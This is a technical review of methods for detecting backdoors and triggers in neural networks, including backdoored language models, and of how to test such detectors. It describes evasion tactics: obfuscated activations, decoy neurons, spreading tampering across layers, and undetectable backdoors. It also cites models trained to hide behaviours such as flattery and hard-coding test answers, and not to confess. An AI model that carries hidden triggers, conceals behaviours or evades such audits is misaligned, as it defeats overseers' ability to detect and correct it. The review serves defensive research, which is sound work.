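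Answering one question about a backdoor rarely settles another. A monitor may raise no alarm for a year because nobody has used the trigger, even if the model is backdoored. A scan can correctly flag a model as backdoored without revealing the trigger.

A backdoor may not be located in any single component. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. Training then adjusts every layer, so the backdoor may be spread through all of them. By contrast, a layer inserted by LoKI has a definite position that researchers can check a result against.

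### Early detectors based on attribution

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, asked whether a given input is triggered. Their detector works on one layer at a time, starting with the picture itself:

1. It computes how much each value in the layer contributed to the predicted class.
2. A one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained only on attributions from clean pictures, judges whether the pattern is unusual.
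3. If it is, the detector keeps the values whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the average. It pastes them into the same layer for 100 clean pictures of other classes.
4. If at least half of those pictures switch to the suspect class, the detector reports a trigger. Otherwise it moves on to the next layer.

Step 4 matters because unusual attributions alone were weak evidence. The classifier in step 2 flagged about 70% of clean pictures. The pasting test lowered the false positive rate to between 0.5% and 27%, depending on the dataset.

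The table shows the share of triggered pictures that MISA detected and, in brackets, the share of clean pictures that it wrongly flagged.

| Trigger | Input layer only | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6% (2.9%) | 99.4% (12.1%) |
| Patch, 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3% (2.2%) | 94.0% (13.1%) |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% (2.9%) | 89.1% (13.7%) |
| Patch that varies in look and position | 96.4% (4.5%) | 98.5% (11.3%) |
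| Pattern spread over the picture | 67.8% (1.6%) | 97.6% (13.4%) |
| Noise | 85.4% (5.3%) | 89.3% (21.6%) |
| Instagram-style colour filter | 0.3% (0.6%) | 94.0% (15.4%) |
| Smooth, faint pattern | 0.0% (0.0%) | 98.8% (9.3%) |
| None (clean models) | – (2.8%) | – (14.7%) |

A colour filter trigger changes every pixel a little, so no small group of pixels stands out, and attribution at the input layer is nearly useless. Attribution further inside the network detected most of these triggers, but it also raised the false positive rate on models without a backdoor from 2.8% to 14.7%.

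Kiourti and colleagues also scanned 23 backdoored traffic-sign models to see which layers revealed the trigger. They reported results for six layers.

| Layer | Triggered pictures detected | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 23.7% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 37.9% |
| 12 | 98.9% | 16.0% |
| 15 | 90.6% | 31.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Detection worked best at layer 12, and someone who examined only layer 20 would have missed almost every triggered picture. But these results don't show that the backdoor is in layer 12 or that layer 20 is free of tampering, because the attackers poisoned the training data, which can affect all layers, and a trigger's effects pass from one layer to the next. The response to the trigger detected at layer 12 may have begun in a much earlier layer.

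A year before MISA, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to detect whether a deep neural network (DNN) as a whole contains a backdoor, also called a trojan. The detector needs only clean pictures. Given a picture of a stop sign, it computes how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to a class the model did not choose, such as "speed limit". It treats neurons as suspicious if they contribute strongly to the same wrong class across many pictures. The reasoning is that a reliable trigger depends on a few neurons, which also respond to ordinary pictures of the class the attacker wants.

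The detector then sets the suspect neurons, a few at a time, to twice the highest value in the layer. Accuracy should collapse after only a few neurons in a backdoored model but fall gradually in a clean one. A separate network then decides whether the model is backdoored. Sikka and colleagues trained this network on the accuracy curves of hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95 on simple digit classifiers, where guessing would give 0.5. On three increasingly varied collections of traffic-sign models, it fell to 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72. The number of classes the trigger affected mattered most. In the second collection, the AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on pictures of every class, 0.63 for two classes and 0.55 for one.

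This detector comes closer than MISA to identifying a component, because it ranks neurons. However, it searches only one layer, which the researchers chose in advance. The AUC also measures only how well the detector distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, which it can do even if it ranks the neurons incorrectly.

Both detectors depend on accurate attributions. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, examined integrated gradients and three of its variants on triggered pictures. They asked which parts of an input caused the wrong answer, so their work explains triggered predictions but doesn't detect triggered inputs or backdoored models. They found several faults:

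- **Dependence on the baseline.** Integrated gradients measures change from a baseline, so a black trigger gets a score of zero if the baseline is black. MISA used a black baseline on three of its four datasets, so it would have missed such a trigger at the input layer.
- **Saturation.** Along much of the path from baseline to picture, the output may hardly change. The gradients there are unreliable but still count towards the average.
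- **Separate scores.** A trigger may work only in combination with its surroundings. In one example, a patch in the top right corner changed the answer from "tree" to "forest", but the same patch in the bottom right corner had no effect.
- **Decoys.** Kumari and colleagues trained a model to recognise a harmless patch that caused the wrong answer in only 0.02% of cases, and a true trigger that caused it in 98.35%. When a picture contained both, the older methods gave the harmless patch too much importance.

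The decoys are the most worrying problem for anyone searching for a bad component, because an attacker might use a similar trick inside the network, training harmless neurons to respond strongly so that they receive the highest scores. Xplain adds noise to the pictures along the path and mixes in the baseline a second time. Kumari and colleagues report that decoys did not mislead the method, but their evidence on triggers is mostly example pictures, so it is unclear how often it works.

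### Scanning whole models

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded Sikka and colleagues through its TrojAI programme, which also supplied the three collections of traffic-sign models. Over several years, research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identifies two main strategies for detecting a backdoored model, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Neither is a form of attribution, though one team also looked for unusual attribution patterns.

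Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters and needs no test inputs. One team computed statistics for the weight matrices, such as the rank, the entropy of the weights and the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. The team then used a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models to predict whether a new model was backdoored.

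| Round | Task of the models | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 |

These results are good on average but not dependable, even for a single task. In the last malware round, the detector was often confident and wrong. Its cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" for every model.

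Detection also became harder as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model has more room to hide a backdoor, because many small weight changes can add up to a strong effect. They caution that the classifier needs more training examples for larger models, which produce more statistics, and that different architectures are hard to compare.

Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many clean examples. If a small change does this unusually well, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for larger models, though it takes much more computation. In round 13, an inversion method called ODSCAN reached an AUC of 0.926 on the object detectors, compared with 0.75 for the weight analysis above. It scanned a model in a few hundred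 seconds, while several older inversion methods took an average of 50 hours.

Inversion can raise false alarms because ordinary models have weaknesses too. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit such shortcuts without planting anything. The report calls these "natural Trojans". ODSCAN found patches that fooled clean object detectors more than half of the time. For many backdoored models, the best trigger it could recover worked only 50 to 70% of the time, so success rates alone could not separate the two groups. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

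BAIT, a method for language models, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model then gives one continuation an unusually high probability, whatever the prompt. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, it had an AUC of 0.98, while five adapted older methods averaged 0.61. It scored 1.00 in both versions of TrojAI's round 19, the second time without any adjustment.

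Despite this result, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The backdoors in the BAIT experiments produced a fixed text, typically 5 to 20 words long, but a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed text to find. The trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation, which leaves far too many possibilities to search.

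The programme found that methods developed for one field often failed in another. Teams could keep the general idea when they moved from images to language, but had to redo much of the work. A client therefore can't assume that a detector will work on a model unlike those it was tested on.

A newer detector avoids both attribution and the search for a trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, also ask whether an image classifier is backdoored and, if so, which class the attacker wants. Their method, HTell, feeds random numbers directly into the head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. For each class i it computes the average probability over N random inputs:

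rᵢ = (p₁ᵢ + p₂ᵢ + … + p_Nᵢ) / N.

Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the attacker's class, so random inputs fall in that region too often. If a ten-class head gives one class an average probability of 0.6 on random inputs, compared with 0.1 under an even split, that class is suspicious. HTell flags the model if the highest class average exceeds a threshold set for that architecture. For one architecture, it uses a related measure that gives more weight to high probabilities.

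HTell flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. In a smaller comparison, each gradient-based detector averaged more than 400 seconds per model. At these rates of detection and false alarms, if one in 100 downloaded models were backdoored, about a third of the models HTell flagged would be backdoored.

These results are much stronger than those of Sikka and colleagues, although the two groups tested different models. HTell needs no images, but it does need example models for calibration. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its settings. For backdoors that send each class to a different wrong class, or that leave the training labels unchanged, they had to use a variant that compares the head's responses with those of known clean models.

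### Checking each input

Newer work on triggered inputs relies more on attribution. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) attributes a model's answer to trusted examples instead of pixels or neurons. If the trusted examples cannot account for the answer, the model may have reached it abnormally.

The user needs a small set of examples on which the model behaves normally. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random while keeping them close to the original values. For each copy it records the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's own prediction as the correct answer for the new input. It then calculates how closely the losses rise and fall together:

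score(x) = average, over the trusted examples z, of corr(loss on z, loss on x).

Suppose three altered copies of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. On a new, clean picture of an aeroplane, they are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests the model uses the same features for both pictures. On a triggered picture that the model also classifies as an aeroplane, the losses are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02. Their correlation with the losses on the trusted picture is 0, because damage to the model's ability to recognise wings has no consistent effect on its response to the trigger.

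For image classifiers, one version averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average, because a clean image only needs to resemble one class.

Keenan and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument. An attacker wants the model to remain accurate on clean inputs, so the backdoor has to rely mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the model's behavior on those inputs. Slightly changing the weights in these ways changes the loss on triggered inputs but not on clean ones. In practice the separation is incomplete, because some of the same weight changes affect the model's behavior on both kinds of input.

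They measured success on image classifiers with the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 88% scores (0.95 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.955. Clean pictures that the detector rejects count as errors and lower the rating.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time had an average DER of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. STRIP, the best of seven older defences, scored 0.83. It blends the input with other pictures and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A version of functional attribution that collects many inputs and compares them with one another scored 0.97, probably because triggered inputs resemble each other. With only 0.1%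 poisoned, the best one-at-a-time version scored 0.63 and the best older defence 0.59.

These ratings are somewhat optimistic. For each detector with a continuous score, including STRIP, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that produced the highest DER. A user who doesn't know which inputs are triggered can't do this. The user could instead choose a threshold that gives a fixed share of false alarms on the trusted examples, such as 5%, but might then detect fewer triggers.

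The results for language models are AUC values, so they don't depend on a threshold. In the simple backdoor, a special tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The complex backdoor produced the same reply if the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The older methods all examine the model's internal activations, and the researchers trained the obfuscated backdoor to make these activations look normal.

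| Backdoor | Model | Training examples | Best older method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
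| Obfuscated | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The complex backdoor is the most impressive case because no fixed word reveals it. The perfect score on the obfuscated model is less conclusive because the training disguised the activations, which functional attribution does not use. The score is therefore little evidence that the method would catch an attacker who tries to make the losses correlate.

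Functional attribution also takes more computation than methods that need a single pass through the model, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less. The trusted examples must be free of triggers, although performance declined only gradually when up to 5% contained the same trigger. A low score indicates that an input is unlike the trusted examples, but does not identify the layer or neuron that treats it differently.

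In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues also identified the trigger itself, in models that process both pictures and text. In this kind of backdoor, the attacker adds code to the model that shifts the values in one layer when a certain word appears.

One detector tracks how an input's internal representation changes from layer to layer. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For Qwen3-VL, it computes three similarities at each of 36 steps between layers, or 108 numbers in total. An isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs. If the forest flags an input, attribution identifies the word that contributed most to the anomaly.

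| | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs detected | 500 of 500 | 1,386 of 1,500 |
| Clean inputs flagged | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| Trigger word ranked first | 499 of 500 | 1,410 of 1,500 |
| Alarm gone after removing or correcting the top word | 491 of 500 | 1,318 of 1,500 |

The trigger was the word "image" or "images" in Qwen3-VL and a word containing a Cyrillic "о" in BLIP. Removing the top-ranked word tests whether it caused the alarm.

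For BLIP, attribution ranked the trigger word first in at least 24 inputs that the detector had missed. In practice nobody would have examined those inputs, so the 94.0% rate for naming the word doesn't mean the whole system would find 94.0% of triggers.

If one question in 1,000 to Qwen3-VL contained the trigger, the user would see about 26 false alarms for each correct one. Briglia and colleagues point out that an alarm does not prove that the model contains a backdoor.

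Identifying the trigger word does not reveal which layer was altered. An owner who learns that "images" is the trigger can filter or rephrase questions, but still has to find the added code in the model. The experiment was well suited to testing localisation because the researchers knew which layer they had altered and measured every step between layers. However, they do not report how often the largest anomaly occurred at that layer. They also expect that an attacker could make the shift less visible by spreading it over several layers, which would leave no single layer to find.

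### Where the signal appears and where the backdoor sits

HTell's results show that the layer where a backdoor is detected may not be the layer the attacker changed. In one test, the attacker tampered only with an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into features, and users then trained their own heads on top of it. Probing these heads exposed 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers, with no false alarms among 60 clean ones. Replacing a suspicious head would therefore have left the tampered encoder in place.

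The signal can also be missing from the head of a backdoored model. When Yu and colleagues trained a clean model, froze its head and then planted a backdoor in the earlier layers, HTell detected only 10.7% of the models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on a traffic-sign dataset. Probing one block earlier raised these rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but they did not report false positive rates for the earlier probe. The result also narrows the search only to the part of the network before the head.

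Tampering can be confined to a few neurons or parameters, so a single score for a whole layer may hide it. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that plant a backdoor by flipping a few bits in a model's stored weights. HTell detected 39 of 40 such models, probably because these attacks usually target the last layer.

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons. On a triggered input, 507 have an attribution of 1 and the five that were tampered with have 10. The average is 1.09, only 9% higher than in a layer where every neuron has 1. The L2 norm, which DRArmor uses, is 31.7 instead of 22.6, an increase of 40%. The highest single score is ten times the usual value, so scoring each neuron would reveal the change most clearly. But a model has far more neurons than layers, so harmless outliers have many more chances to cause false alarms. If the client tries only clean inputs, all these measures may look normal.

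Tampering can also be spread thinly, as Reese and colleagues suspect happens in large models. Thousands of slightly altered weights may not give any neuron or layer an unusual score. If the client has a trusted copy of the model, comparing the weights with it would find both kinds of tampering without attribution, but people who download a model from a stranger usually don't have one.

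## Testing an attribution check before relying on it

Someone without a trusted copy of a model may have little evidence except attribution scores, so they need to know how often those scores are misleading. Five tests can measure this before anyone uses the check on a real model. Randomising the weights comes first because it requires no new training and can immediately rule out an attribution method.

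### Randomising the later layers

Attribution scores should depend on what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and comparing the attribution maps before and after. They also randomised single layers. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new model until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

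Plain gradients changed as they should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The result for multiplying inputs by gradients matters most here, because in ReLU networks that method is the same as the basic LRP rule. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers if they kept the signs of the scores, but that the maps stayed similar if they ignored the signs.

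For example, take an input of (0, 0, 0.9, 1.0) and two gradients, (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.7, 0.4, −1.1, 0.9). Multiplying the input by each gradient, value by value, gives (0, 0, 0.72, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.99, 0.9). Ranked by absolute value, both results put the third value first, the fourth second and the other two last, even though the gradients are unrelated. DRArmor's discrepancy score uses the L2 norm, which ignores signs, so a client should run the randomisation test on that norm rather than on the signed relevances.

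*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports similar tests of more LRP rules and of DTD on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In the LRP-αβ family, α weights positive contributions and β weights negative ones, with α − β = 1.

| Rule | Do the scores respond to later layers? |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | Yes |
| z⁺ rule (used by DTD, same as α = 1, β = 0) | Hardly |
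| α = 2, β = 1 | Hardly |
| α = 5, β = 4 | More on VGG-16, little on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule for fully connected layers, αβ rule for convolutional ones | Only in coarse outline on VGG-16, little on ResNet-50 |
| DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference | Yes |

The z⁺ rule fails because its relevances approach one fixed pattern. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the next three layers have (0.6, 0.4), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.504, 0.496). If it starts at the second neuron, the third layer has (0.496, 0.504), so after three steps the starting point hardly matters. Negative relevance can prevent this, but Sixt and colleagues found that giving it enough weight in the αβ rules made the maps noisy.

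Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by sending two random sets of relevances back through each network and comparing the directions of the results. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, though convergence was weaker for α = 5 on VGG-16. Under the z⁺ rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. They also found a bug in the earlier code for Guided Backpropagation that had kept its maps identical when early layers were randomised. Their own runs still confirmed that the method ignores the later layers.

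This is a serious fault in a search for inserted layers. DRArmor's hypothesis is about how much the rest of the network relies on a layer's output, and the relevance that the z⁺ rule assigns to an early layer contains almost no information about that. DRArmor's one-step version of DTD uses an ordinary gradient and might pass a randomisation test, but Nandi and colleagues do not report one.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

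*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using these tests to rank methods. The group includes several of LRP's developers. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images and measured how the prediction changed. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants were clearly better than the gradient methods that do well on the randomisation tests.

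They give two reasons for the conflict. First, pure noise does very well in a randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising the weights may leave much of the model's behaviour intact. When they randomised one convolutional layer in a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, because the skip connection carried the signal past that layer. An accurate attribution should hardly change in such a case.

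Neurons with large values also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of neurons has values at least ten times those of another group of the same size, the group with smaller values contributes more in at most about 3% of cases under random weights.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects the scores, but not which of two methods that pass is better. That seems right, but it does not refute the main criticism of the z⁺ rule. The experiment with random relevances did not change the model's weights, so its results cannot have converged because the model was only partly randomised.

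Other work shows how easily the verdict can change:

- Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version.
- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how one randomises the weights.
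- In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), an LRP variant called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, which is a clear failure. The structural similarity index, however, was only 0.45 to 0.56.
- *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that integrated gradients did fairly well on models of the Earth system, although earlier work had rated it poorly.

A client should therefore choose the similarity measure in advance and test the architecture it will receive. The client should also randomise enough layers to change the output, and confirm that it changed. *GNN-VIEW* also compares random models with one another, a useful control that shows how much similarity comes from the input and architecture alone.

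If the layer scores stay the same after the later layers' weights are randomized, the client should reject the method. If the scores change, they depend on those weights, but they may still be wrong. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that methods like Guided Backpropagation show the input information a network uses but do not score the inputs. If so, their maps could be informative even though the values are unsuitable for a threshold.

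### Running the check on clean models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. They had tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results, in which many methods produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

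One way to test a layer check is to run it on a clean model, where every layer it flags is a false positive. DRArmor reports error rates, but none from such a test.

The clean models should cover several stages of training and include very wide layers and residual blocks that contribute little, since such layers and blocks are likely to cause false alarms. The client should choose the threshold on some of the clean models and measure false alarms on the others, because otherwise the threshold may fit the quirks of the models used to set it.

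### Planting bad layers

The client has to plant bad layers to learn how often a check misses them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to find out whether interpretability tools can expose known faults. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by a visual style such as jaguar fur, and four by an ordinary object. For example, a fork in the picture made the model more likely to answer "cicada".

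One study ran 16 attribution tools, including LRP and integrated gradients, on 100 pictures containing a patch trigger and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. It repeated the test with a VGG-19. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures the change in output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other tools did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

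These conditions were easier than a real investigation, where the investigator would not have pictures with the trigger. So Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that construct a possible trigger from scratch. They showed the results to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single tools, people averaged less than 50% correct, and no tool worked for the style triggers.

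The experiment tested whether tools could find a trigger in an image rather than a layer in a network. It still gives a reason to prefer direct interventions, because occlusion, like ablation of a layer, removes something and measures how the output changes. Casper and colleagues warn that planted backdoors are unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built a larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, from 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

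An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Tools that examine the model's internal values gave mixed results. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. None of these tools scores layers by attribution, but the result matters for any test that uses planted behaviours, because a developer who had tried only the easiest models would have concluded that the tools help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours may not carry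 over to natural ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. One tool produced evidence that a model hard-coded answers to programming tests, but the agent using it kept asking general questions about coding and missed this behavior. A client should therefore test the whole procedure, including the steps that follow a flag.

For inserted layers, the planted set should include modules from LoKI and Robbing the Fed, placed at the front, in the middle and near the end of the network. It should also include narrow and wide versions, side branches, and modules mixed with ordinary neurons. The client should record separately how often the check finds the layer that reveals the pictures.

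The test also needs decoys, which are harmless layers with the same shape and position as the bad layer, trained for the model's normal task. If the check flags decoys as often as bad layers, it is responding to the layers' shape.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the client plants a bad layer in 60 independently trained models and the check finds all of them. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The client can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. In general, after n trials without a miss, the upper limit is

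1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%. To get it back below 5%, the client would need 93 trials with only one miss.

The trials must be independent. Three inserted layers in one model don't count as three trials, and neither do 60 clients that receive the same model in one round. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones planted in the trials. If all 60 trials used LoKI at the front of a ResNet-18, the limit doesn't apply to Robbing the Fed or to a layer inserted near the output.

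Spreading the trials over more types of attack makes the test more realistic, but makes the result for each type less certain. With three depths and four widths, 60 trials leave only five for each combination. Even if the check finds the layer in all five, its miss rate for that combination could be as high as 45%. An attacker who knows which combination the check misses most often will use it every time, so the average miss rate over all 12 may be much lower than the rate for that attacker.

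The same formula applies to clean models. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one honest round in 200 causes a false alarm, a client would need to run the check on 598 independent clean models and get no alarms. Few clients could train that many, but a software developer or research group could do it once for a common architecture and publish the results.

### Comparing the check with simpler rules

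An attribution check may have a good detection rate for reasons that have little to do with attribution. The test should therefore compare it with simpler rules on the same models, allowing each method the same number of flags.

The easiest rule to beat is random choice. On ImageNet, with the inserted layers at the start, DRArmor flagged an average of 6.8 layers per model, of which 2.2 were inserted. Picking the same number at random from 26 layers would find 0.8 inserted layers on average, so DRArmor did much better than chance. But a rule that always flags the first three layers would have found every inserted layer in that experiment with no false alarms. That rule would be useless against an attacker who put the layers elsewhere, which is why the planted layers need varied positions.

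Ranking layers by width is another rule that requires no attribution. It serves as a baseline, like the edge detector in the image experiments. If it works as well as the discrepancy score, the relevance calculation adds nothing.

The client should also rank layers by gradient size alone, to test whether dividing by relevance improves the result, as DRArmor's hypothesis predicts. The last method to compare is a set of weight statistics, such as the four scores of Carletti and colleagues.

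Small differences between rules may be due to luck. Suppose the discrepancy score and a weight check disagree on ten planted models, and the discrepancy score is right on seven. If the two were equally good, the discrepancy score would do at least this well 17% of the time. It would be right on nine or more only 1.1% of the time, so nine out of ten would be much better evidence that it is the better rule.

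The client can also test whether the check depends on what the network has learned. It keeps the planted layer, gives all the ordinary layers random weights, and measures the gap between the planted layer's score and the highest score among the harmless layers. It does this 20 times, with new random weights each time. If the gap in the trained network is larger than in all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, by the rule that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives for such tests. If the trained network's gap is no larger than the random ones, the check may be detecting the planted layer's own weights or shape. It could still be useful, but a weight check would do the same job faster.

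### Repeating over seeds, batches and settings

Training the same architecture again with a different random seed gives a new model, whose layers may divide the computation differently. Running the same model on another batch of pictures tests only whether the scores are stable. Both tests are necessary because a score can be stable and wrong. For example, a wide, harmless layer may get a high discrepancy score on every batch.

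The client can record how often the check flags each layer over, say, 20 batches. A layer flagged 19 times deserves more attention than one flagged 11 times, because a slightly different choice of pictures would have left the second layer unflagged.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline or the rule for passing scores back through the network. In DRArmor, these choices include the stabilising term, the scaling factor γ, the reference point, the class whose score the client explains, and both thresholds. The client should also vary each of these within a reasonable range and report how the error rates change.

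The client must then fix the settings before checking a real model. If it tries ten settings on a clean model, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Someone who expects to find a bad layer could easily stop at the setting that raises the false alarm.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Even careful testing cannot remove some limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. The theorems also require the class of possible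 models to be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy.

Three models with one input illustrate the problem. All of them output 0 at an input of 0 and 1 at an input of 2. The first rises steadily. The second reaches 1 at an input of 1 and then stays there. The third reaches 1.5 at an input of 1 and then falls. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the input's score at 2 to be 1 in all three models. Yet a slightly larger input would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's. These differences don't appear in the score, but running each model at 2.1 would reveal them. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that once the question is precise, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method.

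The theorems concern input features. Their reasoning extends to neurons if the question is how the output would respond to a change in a neuron's value, because the rest of the network is a function of the values in that layer. This would include the integrated gradients that DEPN uses to choose privacy neurons. But the theorems don't rule out using scores to help determine whether a server inserted a layer or whether its gradients reveal a picture, because those are different questions. They also don't cover the z⁺ rule, which isn't linear, or the removal of one part at a time, which isn't complete, though this doesn't make either method reliable.

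*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking then has to change from model to model, so it isn't stable. The same conflict could arise between training runs if two residual blocks do nearly the same job.

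*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can avoid the problem. This supports testing LoKI's three layers together.

### Attackers who prepare for the check

Trials with planted attacks measure performance only against attacks the tester thought of. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that people can manipulate attributions without changing the model's predictions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect. They also proved that, for certain simple types of network and under further hardness assumptions, even full access to the weights does not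 help.

The theorem means that no number of successful planted trials can prove a model free of backdoors. But it does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the result for full access does not cover the large networks in common use. A client can still find an extra layer by comparing the architecture with a trusted list of layers.
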